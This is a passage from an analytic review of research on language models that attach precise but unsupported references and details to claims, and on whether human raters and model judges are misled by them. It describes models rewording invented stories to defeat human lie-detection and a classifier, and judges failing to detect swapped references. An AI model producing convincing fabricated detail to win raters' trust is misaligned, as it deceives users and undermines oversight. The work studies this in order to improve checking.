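These rates are high partly because the questions are hard. They also don't measure false statements alone, since a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper for it. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that the questions in a test called SimpleQA cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites a real paper about the test. The claim is partly false, because SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time, but the real citation makes it look well supported.

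Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well fail less often. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 failed on 58.8 per cent of this test, compared with 71.8 per cent for GPT-5 a few months earlier. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

Search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 39 to 7 per cent for Opus 4.5. The share with unsupported content fell from 74 to 52 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 84 to 30 per cent for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that models get titles right more often because titles appear widely on the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Kalai and Vempala gave the same reason for expecting few invented references. A current model with search is therefore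 less likely to make up a trial by Hartwell and Lindqvist than to cite a real trial of something else and attach the 23 per cent figure to it.

Models can also decline to answer, which avoids giving false details. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and papers that did not exist, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined more often when the work did not exist, and were more likely to make up an answer when it was obscure. The researchers think a few traces of a work in the training text prompt a model to guess, while an invented work has no traces there. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects. All the models declined far more often on these short questions than in the long conversations,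 which called for explanations and sources.

In the long conversations, the models were told to cite a reference for every factual claim, so the presence of a reference could not have helped a reader tell good claims from bad. The amount of detail varied between settings. On the legal questions, Fan and colleagues ran two models with different amounts of reasoning and counted the different references they gave.

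| Model and reasoning effort | Different references | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 647 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 798 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 882 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 920 | 25.7% |
| Opus 4.5, low | 734 | 46.2% |
| Opus 4.5, medium | 895 | 44.7% |
| Opus 4.5, high | 1,073 | 44.8% |

When Opus 4.5 gave 46 per cent more references, its failure rate stayed practically the same. GPT-5.2 had lower failure rates at the settings where it gave more references, but most of the improvement came from switching reasoning on at all. After that, the number of references kept increasing while the failure rate rose and then fell. Detail was therefore a sign of better answers in GPT-5.2 but not in Opus 4.5.

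This still compares settings, and a user normally sees answers from only one. Estimating *d* for a model would require comparing its supported and failed claims under the same setting. Fan and colleagues sorted the failures by reference and content, but did not report whether failed claims contained fewer names, numbers or dates than supported ones. Sui and colleagues and Markowitz and colleagues measured style, and Pfründer and colleagues counted named items in stories whose facts came from people. None of the four applied verifiability coding to a model's own errors, so their results can't show whether *d* is zero, slightly positive or negative. They do show that leading models attach precise, checkable references to many claims that those references do not support.

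## Whether readers take a model's detail as a sign of truth

If a year and a sample size make readers believe in the trial by Hartwell and Lindqvist, then giving more detail should also make people more believable. Psychologists have tested this on mock jurors and on people judging whether someone is lying. Fewer researchers have tested it on a model's answers, and most of them changed the answers' length or wording along with the detail.

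### How people treat detail from other people

In the late 1980s, the psychologists Bell and Loftus asked mock jurors to read about a civil case in which the two sides' eyewitnesses contradicted each other. The amount of detail each side's witnesses gave partly determined whom the jurors found credible and how negligent they judged each party to be. In a second case, about a robbery and murder, the amount of detail from the prosecution's eyewitness also affected judgements of guilt. Some jurors reasoned that a witness who remembered trivial things must also remember the culprit well.

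That reasoning can be wrong, and the effect doesn't always appear. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, a short web article, cites a 1981 study in which people who identified a culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less accurately. It also cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994), in which minor details had no statistically significant effect on judgements of honesty. The results may not conflict, since a juror can think a detailed witness has a better memory without thinking her more honest. Readers of a chatbot's answer mostly want to know whether it is accurate, so the jurors' inference about memory may be the closer parallel.

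In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) pooled 153 samples to find which of 66 features of a statement or speaker correlate with being judged a liar. The number of details had a correlation of −0.37 with that judgment, whereas an earlier meta-analysis had found a correlation of −0.20 with actual lying. Judges therefore correctly associated sparse detail with lying, but detail was more strongly correlated with their verdicts than with the truth.

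Most people would not say they rely on detail to judge whether someone is lying. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51, yet Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of only −0.15 between eye contact and judgments that someone was lying. They warn that people may not know how they reach these judgments, so a questionnaire about signs of lying may only record a stereotype.

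People can give weight to detail and still detect lies badly. If detail were the only link between whether a statement is a lie and whether people judge it to be one, the two would correlate at about 0.07 (0.20 × 0.37). People giving yes-or-no verdicts on an even mix of truths and lies would then be right about 54 per cent of the time. This matches Bond and DePaulo's average partly by luck, because judges also use other signs, but the calculation shows how little a weak sign helps even when people use it sensibly.

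These correlations don't prove that detail itself persuades anyone. A speaker who gives more detail may also seem more competent, and seeming incompetent correlated much more strongly with being judged to be lying (0.59).

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a precise figure as a sign that the person giving it is confident. A reader who does the same with a chatbot would think it more confident when it says "23 per cent" than when it says "about a quarter".

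### Stories reworded to seem true

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested readers on text that a model had reworded. They used 505 stories from Hippocorpus, the collection of recalled and invented stories that Pfründer and colleagues also used. In the first study, 981 people each read ten stories and rated them from 0 to 10, some for truthfulness and others only for detail. They all knew that some stories were invented.

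Some participants read the invented stories as people had written them, and others read versions reworded by GPT-4-turbo. For one version, the researchers told the model to make the story appear truthful and keep it about the same length. For the other, they explained that liars avoid checkable details and told it to add only uncheckable ones. They left the true stories unchanged. The participants didn't know about the rewording until afterwards.

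In the second study, 302 people rated only detail. This time GPT-4o reworded the invented stories, either to persuade readers who treat detail as a sign of truth or to fool a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases.

| Version of the invented stories | What people rated | True stories | Invented stories | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Truth | 6.00 | 6.13 | −0.07 |
| Plain rewording | Truth | 5.88 | 6.34 | −0.25 |
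| Uncheckable details added | Truth | 6.38 | 6.50 | −0.22 |
| Original | Detail | 6.73 | 6.23 | 0.30 |
| Plain rewording | Detail | 6.86 | 6.55 | 0.21 |
| Uncheckable details added | Detail | 6.37 | 5.99 | 0.09 |
| Aimed at readers (second study) | Detail | 6.87 | 6.93 | −0.04 |
| Aimed at the classifier (second study) | Detail | 7.07 | 6.53 | 0.36 |

With the original stories, people who rated detail gave true stories higher scores than invented ones. The heuristic worked, but less well than in the research that introduced it; the AUC was 0.58, against 0.71 to 0.75 for the alibis. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that some details had faded, because people were recalling events from up to six months before. The invented stories also started from summaries of real events, and each story's score averaged only about three ratings, which leaves a lot of noise.

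People who rated the original stories for truth couldn't tell the true ones from the lies. After the plain rewording, they rated the lies as more truthful than the truths. The reworded lies averaged 206 words and the true stories 311, so extra length can't have convinced readers.

Better writing might explain the change. One original story includes the line "Me and me wife rented a log cabin", while in the model's version "my wife and I" travel to Italy and rent a charming one. Hartwig and Bond found that people who seem incompetent are more often judged to be lying, so if readers connect clumsy writing with incompetence, they would tend to suspect the clumsy writer of lying. But the study didn't vary fluency separately, and about a third of the change came from the true stories, which scored 0.12 lower although nobody had altered them. They may have looked rough beside the polished lies,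 or these participants may have been stricter.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that rewording also made the heuristic ineffective, but their first study is weak evidence for this. After the plain rewording, *d* for ratings of detail was 0.21, with a 99 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.44, which only just includes zero. The heuristic would still have worked by the more usual 5 per cent standard. With about 500 stories, chance could also easily have produced the fall from 0.30 to 0.21.

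The results for added uncheckable details are harder to use because the printed values of *d* don't match the averages beside them. The averages give a *d* of about −0.07 for truth and 0.23 for detail, which would mean that adding uncheckable details had little effect on either judgement. In one example, the model added lush forest and a moonlit lake around the cabin, but overall these versions scored no closer to the true stories for detail than versions that were only reworded.

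The second study is more convincing. When the model knew that readers would look for detail, its versions of the lies scored as high as the true stories, even though they were about a third shorter. When it aimed at the classifier, readers could still tell truths from lies by detail. The classifier had the opposite weakness: it was right about 51 per cent of the stories when the rewording targeted it, and 63 per cent when the rewording targeted readers. (The abstract presents the *d* of −0.07 as another result for targeted rewording, but in the table it belongs to direct ratings of the original stories.)

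Someone with a false alibi could therefore ask a chatbot to make it sound detailed, and investigators who relied on a quick impression of detail might no longer notice anything missing. They might still notice if they counted checkable details, but nobody counted them here. The instruction was to add detail of any kind, and when Pfründer and colleagues had Llama reword stories from the same collection, the number of named times and quantities fell.

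The rewordings aimed at readers were also about 27 words longer on average than the others and used rarer words. Extra length alone probably doesn't explain the result, because in the first study the plain rewording removed a quarter of the words from the lies without making them seem less detailed. The rarer words could still have made the rewordings seem more detailed.

### Judging by detail without being told to

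Nobody tells ordinary users, or raters comparing two chatbot answers, to look only at detail. Showing that detail misleads them therefore requires evidence that they rely on it without being told to.

At first sight, the experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that readers don't take detail as a sign of truth. People who rated truth saw the same original stories as people who rated detail, but their ratings did not favour the true stories, which were more detailed. Verschuere and colleagues found the same contrast between truth and detail ratings with alibis. These results could mean that detail has little influence on readers unless somebody points it out. If so, a model's invented names and figures would do little harm.

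The experiment was too small to show whether readers rely on detail. If they rely on it moderately, as the correlation of 0.37 from Hartwig and Bond implies, the true stories should have been rated about 0.11 standard deviations higher in truth, because they were rated 0.30 standard deviations higher in detail (0.37 × 0.30). The measured difference was −0.07, with a 99 per cent interval from −0.30 to 0.16. That interval includes both 0.11 and zero, the difference expected if readers don't rely on detail at all.

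Readers' other habits could also hide an effect of detail. If readers trust both detail and polished writing, they might rate a detailed but clumsy true story the same as a vague but smooth false one. A better test would vary the detail in the answers and ask readers only whether they believe them.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by varying the length of answers. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with an answer from one of three models, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The questions were a mix of trivia and multiple-choice items from academic and professional subjects. The answers came in nine styles, combining three degrees of certainty with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending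 on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, of about nine words, had no explanation and gave only the answer and how sure the model supposedly was.

People had more confidence in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more still in one with a long explanation. Both differences are fairly secure. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there isn't, was 25 for long over short explanations and above 100 for short over none.

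Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for people's confidence averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The data were about four times more probable if the true AUCs were equal than if they differed.

Both figures are low partly because the model's "I am sure" or "I am not sure" appeared regardless of how likely the model was to be right, and participants gave these phrases a lot of weight. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, readers' AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities gave 0.75 to 0.78. Much of the information about reliability in those probabilities therefore didn't reach readers through the text.

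The participants mostly had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A rater who compares answers on a subject she hasn't studied is in a similar position.

The experiment separates an explanation's length from its stated certainty, but not from its amount of detail. A longer explanation can include more names, figures and reasons, but it can also repeat itself. In one example, about two carts that collide and stick together, the long version defines velocity, says that the carts will move at the same speed and then repeats the answer. Almost none of this would count as checkable detail in an alibi. Readers' confidence can therefore rise without names or citations,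 and some of the trust that people seem to place in detail may come from seeing any explanation at all.

Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. But Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People who had come to trust models on easier, everyday questions would have been overconfident here even if the explanations had no effect on them.

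The results also suggest that it would help to match a model's stated certainty to its internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two happened to match, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can evidently use a sign of reliability in the text if it is related to whether the answer is right.

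### False specifics in short answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether people believed answers that contained invented material. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions, one accurate, one with a subtle fabrication, and one with a large, noticeable fabrication. In one example, "white" in the accurate answer becomes a pale violet hue in the second and a brilliant neon green that space agencies have supposedly kept secret in the third.

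Each of 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half the participants saw every answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| | Accurate | Subtle fabrication | Large fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
| Rated correctly, all participants | 72% | 29% | 53% |
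| Rated correctly, without the warning | — | 25% | 48% |
| Rated correctly, with the warning | — | 32% | 57% |
| "Liked" | 71% | 52% | 34% |

A rating counted as correct if it was 4 or 5 for an accurate answer, or 1 or 2 for a fabricated one, so someone rating at random would get 40 per cent right. People scored below 40 per cent on the subtle fabrications, with or without the warning, and clicked "like" on about half of them.

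The warning made people somewhat more suspicious of both kinds of fabrication and did not lower their ratings of accurate answers. They also clicked "dislike" more often on fabricated answers, but they were no less likely to "like" or share them, so a rater might doubt an answer and still approve of it.

Nahar and colleagues asked people afterwards why they had judged answers to be fabricated. Unverifiable claims were mentioned by 70.64 per cent, logical errors by 58 per cent and a lack of common sense by 57.52 per cent. If people distrust claims that nobody can check, they may find a claim with a date and a reference reassuring, so fabricated details could mislead them.

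The survey is only weak evidence of this. "Unverifiable" could mean that a claim gave nothing to look up, or just that the participant didn't know whether it was true. Participants also explained their judgements only after the task, and such explanations can be unreliable. In Hartwig and Bond's comparison, people said they relied on gaze, but their verdicts followed detail more closely. The survey participants' ratings show that many missed subtle fabrications, whatever they said they looked for.

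The ratings also don't show whether detail made the fabrications believable. A pale violet hue is about as specific as a neon green one, but much less startling. The subtle fabrications were closer to the accurate answers, like lies inside a mostly true story. People may have caught the large ones because they were implausible.

### Explanations that raise trust

Two papers from 2026 examined whether explanations make people or models trust predictions too much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. For each case, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive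 style.

Participants followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it stood alone. Their decisions were no more accurate overall, because much of the increase seemed to come from cases in which the model was wrong. That breakdown was exploratory and needs to be repeated. The more persuasive styles produced no further increase, and reliance seemed to drop again with the extreme style.

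Marusich and colleagues also measured calibration, here meaning whether people were right more often when they felt more confident. They found no evidence that explanations improved or worsened it. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which may have kept them from becoming overconfident. People who rate chatbot answers usually don't get this feedback.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, but the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. The models assessed forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with an explanation of how the forecast was made. In one experiment, they estimated how far off the forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

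| Explanation shown | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The explanation for a different forecast served as a placebo. It had the same structure and fluency as a real one but discussed the figures behind the wrong week's forecast. The models were given the right figures, so they could have detected the mismatch. Neither kind of explanation improved their accuracy. Both raised average confidence slightly, although the increase for the placebo fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content.

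This conclusion is tentative, because the increases were about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and finding no difference between real and placebo explanations doesn't prove that they have the same effect. In another of the experiments, most of the rise in confidence came from numerical data about the forecasts, and adding an explanation to the data produced no significant further increase. In a third, explanations slightly improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

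The explanations did the clearest harm when the researchers fed false past consumption figures into the forecasting program. The models flagged 30 per cent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when given no explanation, but only 15 per cent when given one. The explanations described the false figures faithfully and fluently. A reader could make the same mistake with a well-written summary of an invented trial, because a summary can be coherent whether or not the trial took place.

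The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Marusich and colleagues found that people relied on predictions more but were no worse calibrated. Lukassen and colleagues tested models instead, and found small changes in confidence that varied by task. The result for models matters mainly where developers use model judges in place of human raters.

### Telling detail apart from length and fluency

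These experiments make it likely that features unrelated to truth affect readers' trust in a model's text, but they don't show how much of the effect is due to checkable detail. Steyvers and colleagues added words, some of which may have been details. Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were while keeping their lengths similar, and the explanations mainly discussed facts that participants could already see in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues came closest to isolating detail by asking a model for more of it, but the wording changed as well.

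A researcher could separate the effects of specific detail, length and fluency by rewriting one answer in several ways. To test detail, she could take the chatbot's answer about cold water and replace "a 2017 trial of 214 adults" with "a recent trial of many adults", and "23 per cent" with "about a quarter". Both descriptions of the trial have six words and read equally smoothly, but only the original gives a date and a number. To test length, she could keep the specifics and add sentences that repeat the answer. To test fluency, she could keep the content and length but make the grammar clumsy.

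Two levels of each feature give eight versions of every answer. If each reader sees only one version of an answer and rates only how likely it is to be true, the researcher can measure the effect of detail at each length and level of fluency. She would also need to check that the vague versions don't sound less certain, since stated certainty had a strong effect in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

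The experiment would have to include both true and false answers to show whether readers trust precise answers more than they should. A researcher could also use the placebo method, attaching a real reference from one answer to a different answer while keeping the number of names and dates the same. If readers believed the answer just as much, they would be responding to the presence of a reference rather than to whether it supports the answer.

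## Whether the chance to check protects raters

A rater who can look things up doesn't have to rely on how an answer reads. Citations are the clearest case, because each one names a document that she can open and compare with the claim. An interviewer who uses the information protocol benefits just from announcing a check, but a rater has to do at least some of the checking herself.

### Votes on answers with citations

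*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots that could search the web. The answers appeared side by side with clickable links, and users could vote at any time for either answer, a tie or neither. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 people held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes.

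The researchers then added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns a gap between two scores into a chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that users tended to prefer the answer with more of that feature. The last column gives the chance of winning for an answer that has one unit more of the feature than an otherwise equal answer, presumably one standard deviation.

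| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two coefficients are nearly equal. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be responding just to the presence of a reference. If so, citing a real trial of something else would help the answer about cold water roughly as much as citing one that supported it. CREST's warning that a real name proves little would apply to most voters on the site.

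The evidence for this is weaker than the number of votes suggests. The analysis of support covers only about 800 conversations, because fetching and reading the cited pages was expensive. A language model labeled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and people checked only some of its labels. Some pages labeled irrelevant were on related subjects, or nearly supported a claim that went slightly beyond them, so a user who clicked on the link could easily have found nothing wrong. The claim might also have been true despite the poor citation.

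The analysis also counts claims instead of measuring the share that had support. A long answer with many cited claims tends to have more supported claims and more unsupported ones, and users liked long answers. Miroyan and colleagues describe the whole analysis as correlational. They adjusted the chatbots' overall scores for length and citations together, but the coefficients in the table don't show how much citations matter when answers are equally long.

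The coefficient for citations was largest when users wanted an analysis and was not statistically significant when they wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging. This may be because a programmer can run the suggested fix and see whether it works, so she needs references less.

In a separate test on a general chat site, Miroyan and colleagues compared one model with and without web search, and hid the citations so that they couldn't sway the vote. Neither version won overall (143 votes for search, 156 against and 245 ties), but users preferred the search version for factual questions. The researchers attribute this to the precise figures, dates and names that search provides. They may be right, but their comparison only weakly supports this explanation. A model judge found precise details in 54 per cent of the search answers to factual questions and 41 per cent of the answers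 without search, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.26). Users may also have preferred the search answers because more of them were correct.

### Researchers with access to the sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. The researchers had access to the cited sources. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents, so neither model had more material to work from.

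Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. Six citations to six different papers give an entropy of 2.58. If five of the six go to one paper and the last to another, the entropy is 0.65, and if all six go to one paper, it is zero.

An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity made it 1.8 points more likely to win, although the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5. These estimates hold the other features constant, including length and how much of the content was missing from the rival answer. Length made no clear difference.

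A second collection, with only 169 comparisons by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them, showed the same pattern with larger effects. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6.5 points, and more diverse citations raised it by 11.7. Some answers had a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no sentence cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points.

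The penalty for mismatches shows that these raters paid attention to references. It doesn't show that they opened any, because a rater can spot a missing entry by scrolling to the end of the answer. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results can't show whether experts would have rejected the irrelevant citations that the public seemed to reward.

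### Explaining the conflict

Access to sources can't explain the difference on its own, since Search Arena users could click on links too. Expertise is a more plausible explanation. A researcher may know which papers matter in her field and find a sentence with five references tiresome, while a member of the public may take them as a sign of thorough work. But the two groups also judged answers to different kinds of question, from different models, so we can't attribute the gap to expertise alone.

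Part of the conflict may come from what each team held constant. When Hou and colleagues compare two answers with equal diversity, the one with more citations must either repeat sources or spread its citations less evenly, so their negative result for the number of citations partly reflects a dislike of repetition. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate number from diversity, so an answer with more citations in their data would often have had a wider range of sources as well. An answer one standard deviation higher on both measures would still lose about 1.8 points with Hou's researchers (1.8 − 3.5, before rounding), but that disadvantage is small and could be partly due to chance.

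The retrieved documents could also explain some of the preference for citations. In Search Arena each model ran its own search, and a version of one model that retrieved more material won 64 per cent of its contests, compared with 58 per cent for the ordinary version. Answers with more citations may have contained more information. Length could also explain some of the preference. Miroyan and colleagues have published their data, so another team could repeat the analysis with controls for length, diversity and content to see how much of the preference remains.

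### Model judges without look-up

Hou and colleagues gave four language models the same pairs of answers, and none of the models could open the sources. Skywork is the only one trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how many percentage points an increase of one standard deviation in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning in the larger collection. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

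| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Greater length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| More content that the rival lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

All four models favoured diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, though the models could not see what the sources contained. The models differed in how they weighted the number of citations, so a developer who replaced one judge with another could change how much repeated referencing lowers an answer's rating. In the smaller collection, the researchers clearly penalised mismatched references, but the models showed no such clear penalty.

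To test whether the models detected faulty references, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text alone. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the models' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses so that each title linked to another paper, a fault that a rater would discover by clicking, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the models.

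Random past years also affected the models more than future years did, even though future years are obviously impossible. Perhaps the models had memorized when some of the papers came out, or the random years made the references look old. Either way, a judge that overlooks an impossible date is not checking references as a careful reader would.

Computer code can also contain invented references. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) had three advanced models insert plausible errors into real programs. The errors included calls to nonexistent functions, invented parameters, undefined variables and lines that loaded fictitious software packages. Three smaller models then received the inserted code and its surroundings, without any warning that it might be wrong, and classified it as correct or incorrect. The "fool rate" is the share of these three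 models that classified the faulty code as correct.

The judges could often check for an undefined variable by reading the code they were given. A package is normally outside the file, so a judge that can't search has to remember whether a package with that name exists. Look-up should therefore help most with package names, as it does with the title of a trial. It also takes little effort, because a program can query a public register of packages without human help.

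### What people catch with the evidence in front of them

Votes can't show what checking achieves, because nobody recorded who had checked. Some experiments get closer by putting the evidence on the screen.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people each judge 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, both of these, or the model's arguments for each side. The explanations gave the right verdict for 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when the model's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

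| Evidence shown | Model right | Model wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | — |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | — |

The group that saw both the passages and an explanation is the closest to a rater with a cited answer, because the explanation cited the passages shown beside it. People in this group took slightly longer than those with passages alone, which suggests that they read at least some of the sources. Even so, when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who never saw it. These figures are rough, with 16 people in each group and about four wrong explanations per person, but having the sources next to a wrong explanation did not reliably protect people from it.

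The model was an early one, and newer models' explanations would probably be right more often. But people might not do any better when a newer model is wrong, and Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found much the same weakness. They recruited 162 people to check details that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30 per cent of the details were false, and the researchers had matched them to the true ones in format and precision. For example, one article reported that leaving food out for predators had cut attacks on nests from 53 to 22 per cent. In the false version, breeding success had risen by 35 per cent and sightings of predators had fallen by 70 per cent.

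One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86, 83 and 81 per cent, but the groups differed greatly in how they treated false details. If 30 per cent of the details are false, the share of errors caught equals (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3)/0.6, where acceptance is the share of all details that people called correct. The last column uses this formula.

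| Evidence shown | Seconds per detail | Details accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | About 41% |

People given the article or the paragraphs caught most of the errors, even though the false details were as specific as the true ones. People given the explanation missed more than half. They also trusted the model that had produced the details more than the other groups did, although they didn't rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the article or the paragraphs.

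This was a hard test of explanations, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the explaining model to justify each detail, true or false, while telling participants that a different AI would check the detail. Sometimes the model still wrote that the detail was wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more. People who saw the paragraphs also rejected more of the true details, about 16 per cent compared with 9 per cent for people with the whole article, by the same arithmetic.

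Sources also made people rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, while explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) summarise the experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, where they review research on how people use AI advice. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

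This can be true even if Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations. A source protects readers who open it and find the relevant passage, so the benefit to raters depends on how often they check. A source may also reassure readers who only see that it is there.

### How often anyone looks

Researchers have hardly measured whether the chance to check protects raters. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI advice. All 18 examined whether people relied on the advice, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Even then, researchers often tried to encourage checking and inferred from people's final decisions whether it had happened.

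The *Search Arena* data include votes, conversations and the pages each model retrieved, but not which links users opened. Hou and colleagues know that their annotators could consult the sources, but not whether they did. Irons and colleagues deliberately removed the people who would have been most informative here. They discarded an article if the participant never opened it, or had looked at the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of its five details, and they replaced any participant with two or more discarded articles. Their results therefore show how well people check when they look at the evidence.

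The time that checking takes is an indirect clue. Answers in Search Arena averaged about six citations, so a rater comparing two answers would have about twelve to check. At 46 seconds per citation, the time spent by the people with the full article, the citations alone would take about nine minutes. At the two and a half minutes per claim that people took to read passages from Wikipedia, they would take half an hour. Raters with only a few minutes per item, like those in the studies by CH-Wang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, could check some of the citations, but not all twelve.

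Asking people to be careful may not change much. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who saw no warning. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, perhaps because people then knew what to check first.

### Checking only some of the details

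A rater doesn't have to check everything to catch a bad answer. Suppose an answer contains three false details and she checks each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. She misses all three with probability (1 − *p*)³, so her chance of checking at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)³.

This is 27 per cent if *p* is 0.1 and 88 per cent if *p* is 0.5. These figures hold only if every check exposes the error. If checks expose it only 74 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for people with the full article, *p* in the formula becomes 0.74*p*.

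| Chance of checking each detail | One false detail | Three false details | Three, with imperfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 21% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 75% |

The values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. But the table supports part of the reply that precise claims are easier to refute. A model that invents several specifics gives the rater several chances to catch it, so even fairly casual checking could expose an answer with several inventions.

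The calculation overstates the chance of catching a false answer if some raters check far more than others. Suppose one rater in ten checks every citation and the other nine check none. Each citation still has a 10 per cent chance of being checked, but the chance of catching the answer with three false details is also 10 per cent, not 27. If half of the raters check everything and half check nothing, the chance of catching it is 50 per cent, not 88. Such differences between raters seem likely, because a conscientious rater who opens the first link will probably open the second.

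True details can also hide a false one. If one of an answer's three citations is false, a rater with time to check only one has a one in three chance of picking it. With ten citations, her chance falls to one in ten, even though each claim is just as easy to check.

A developer could raise *p* without asking raters to work faster. A program can confirm that every cited paper exists before the rater sees the answer. It can also show her the passage that best matches each claim, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Hou and colleagues recommend such tools for human raters, and access to the cited documents for model judges. For current models with web search, the passages would matter more than the existence check, since the papers these models cite usually exist.

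## Whether training on ratings rewards invented detail

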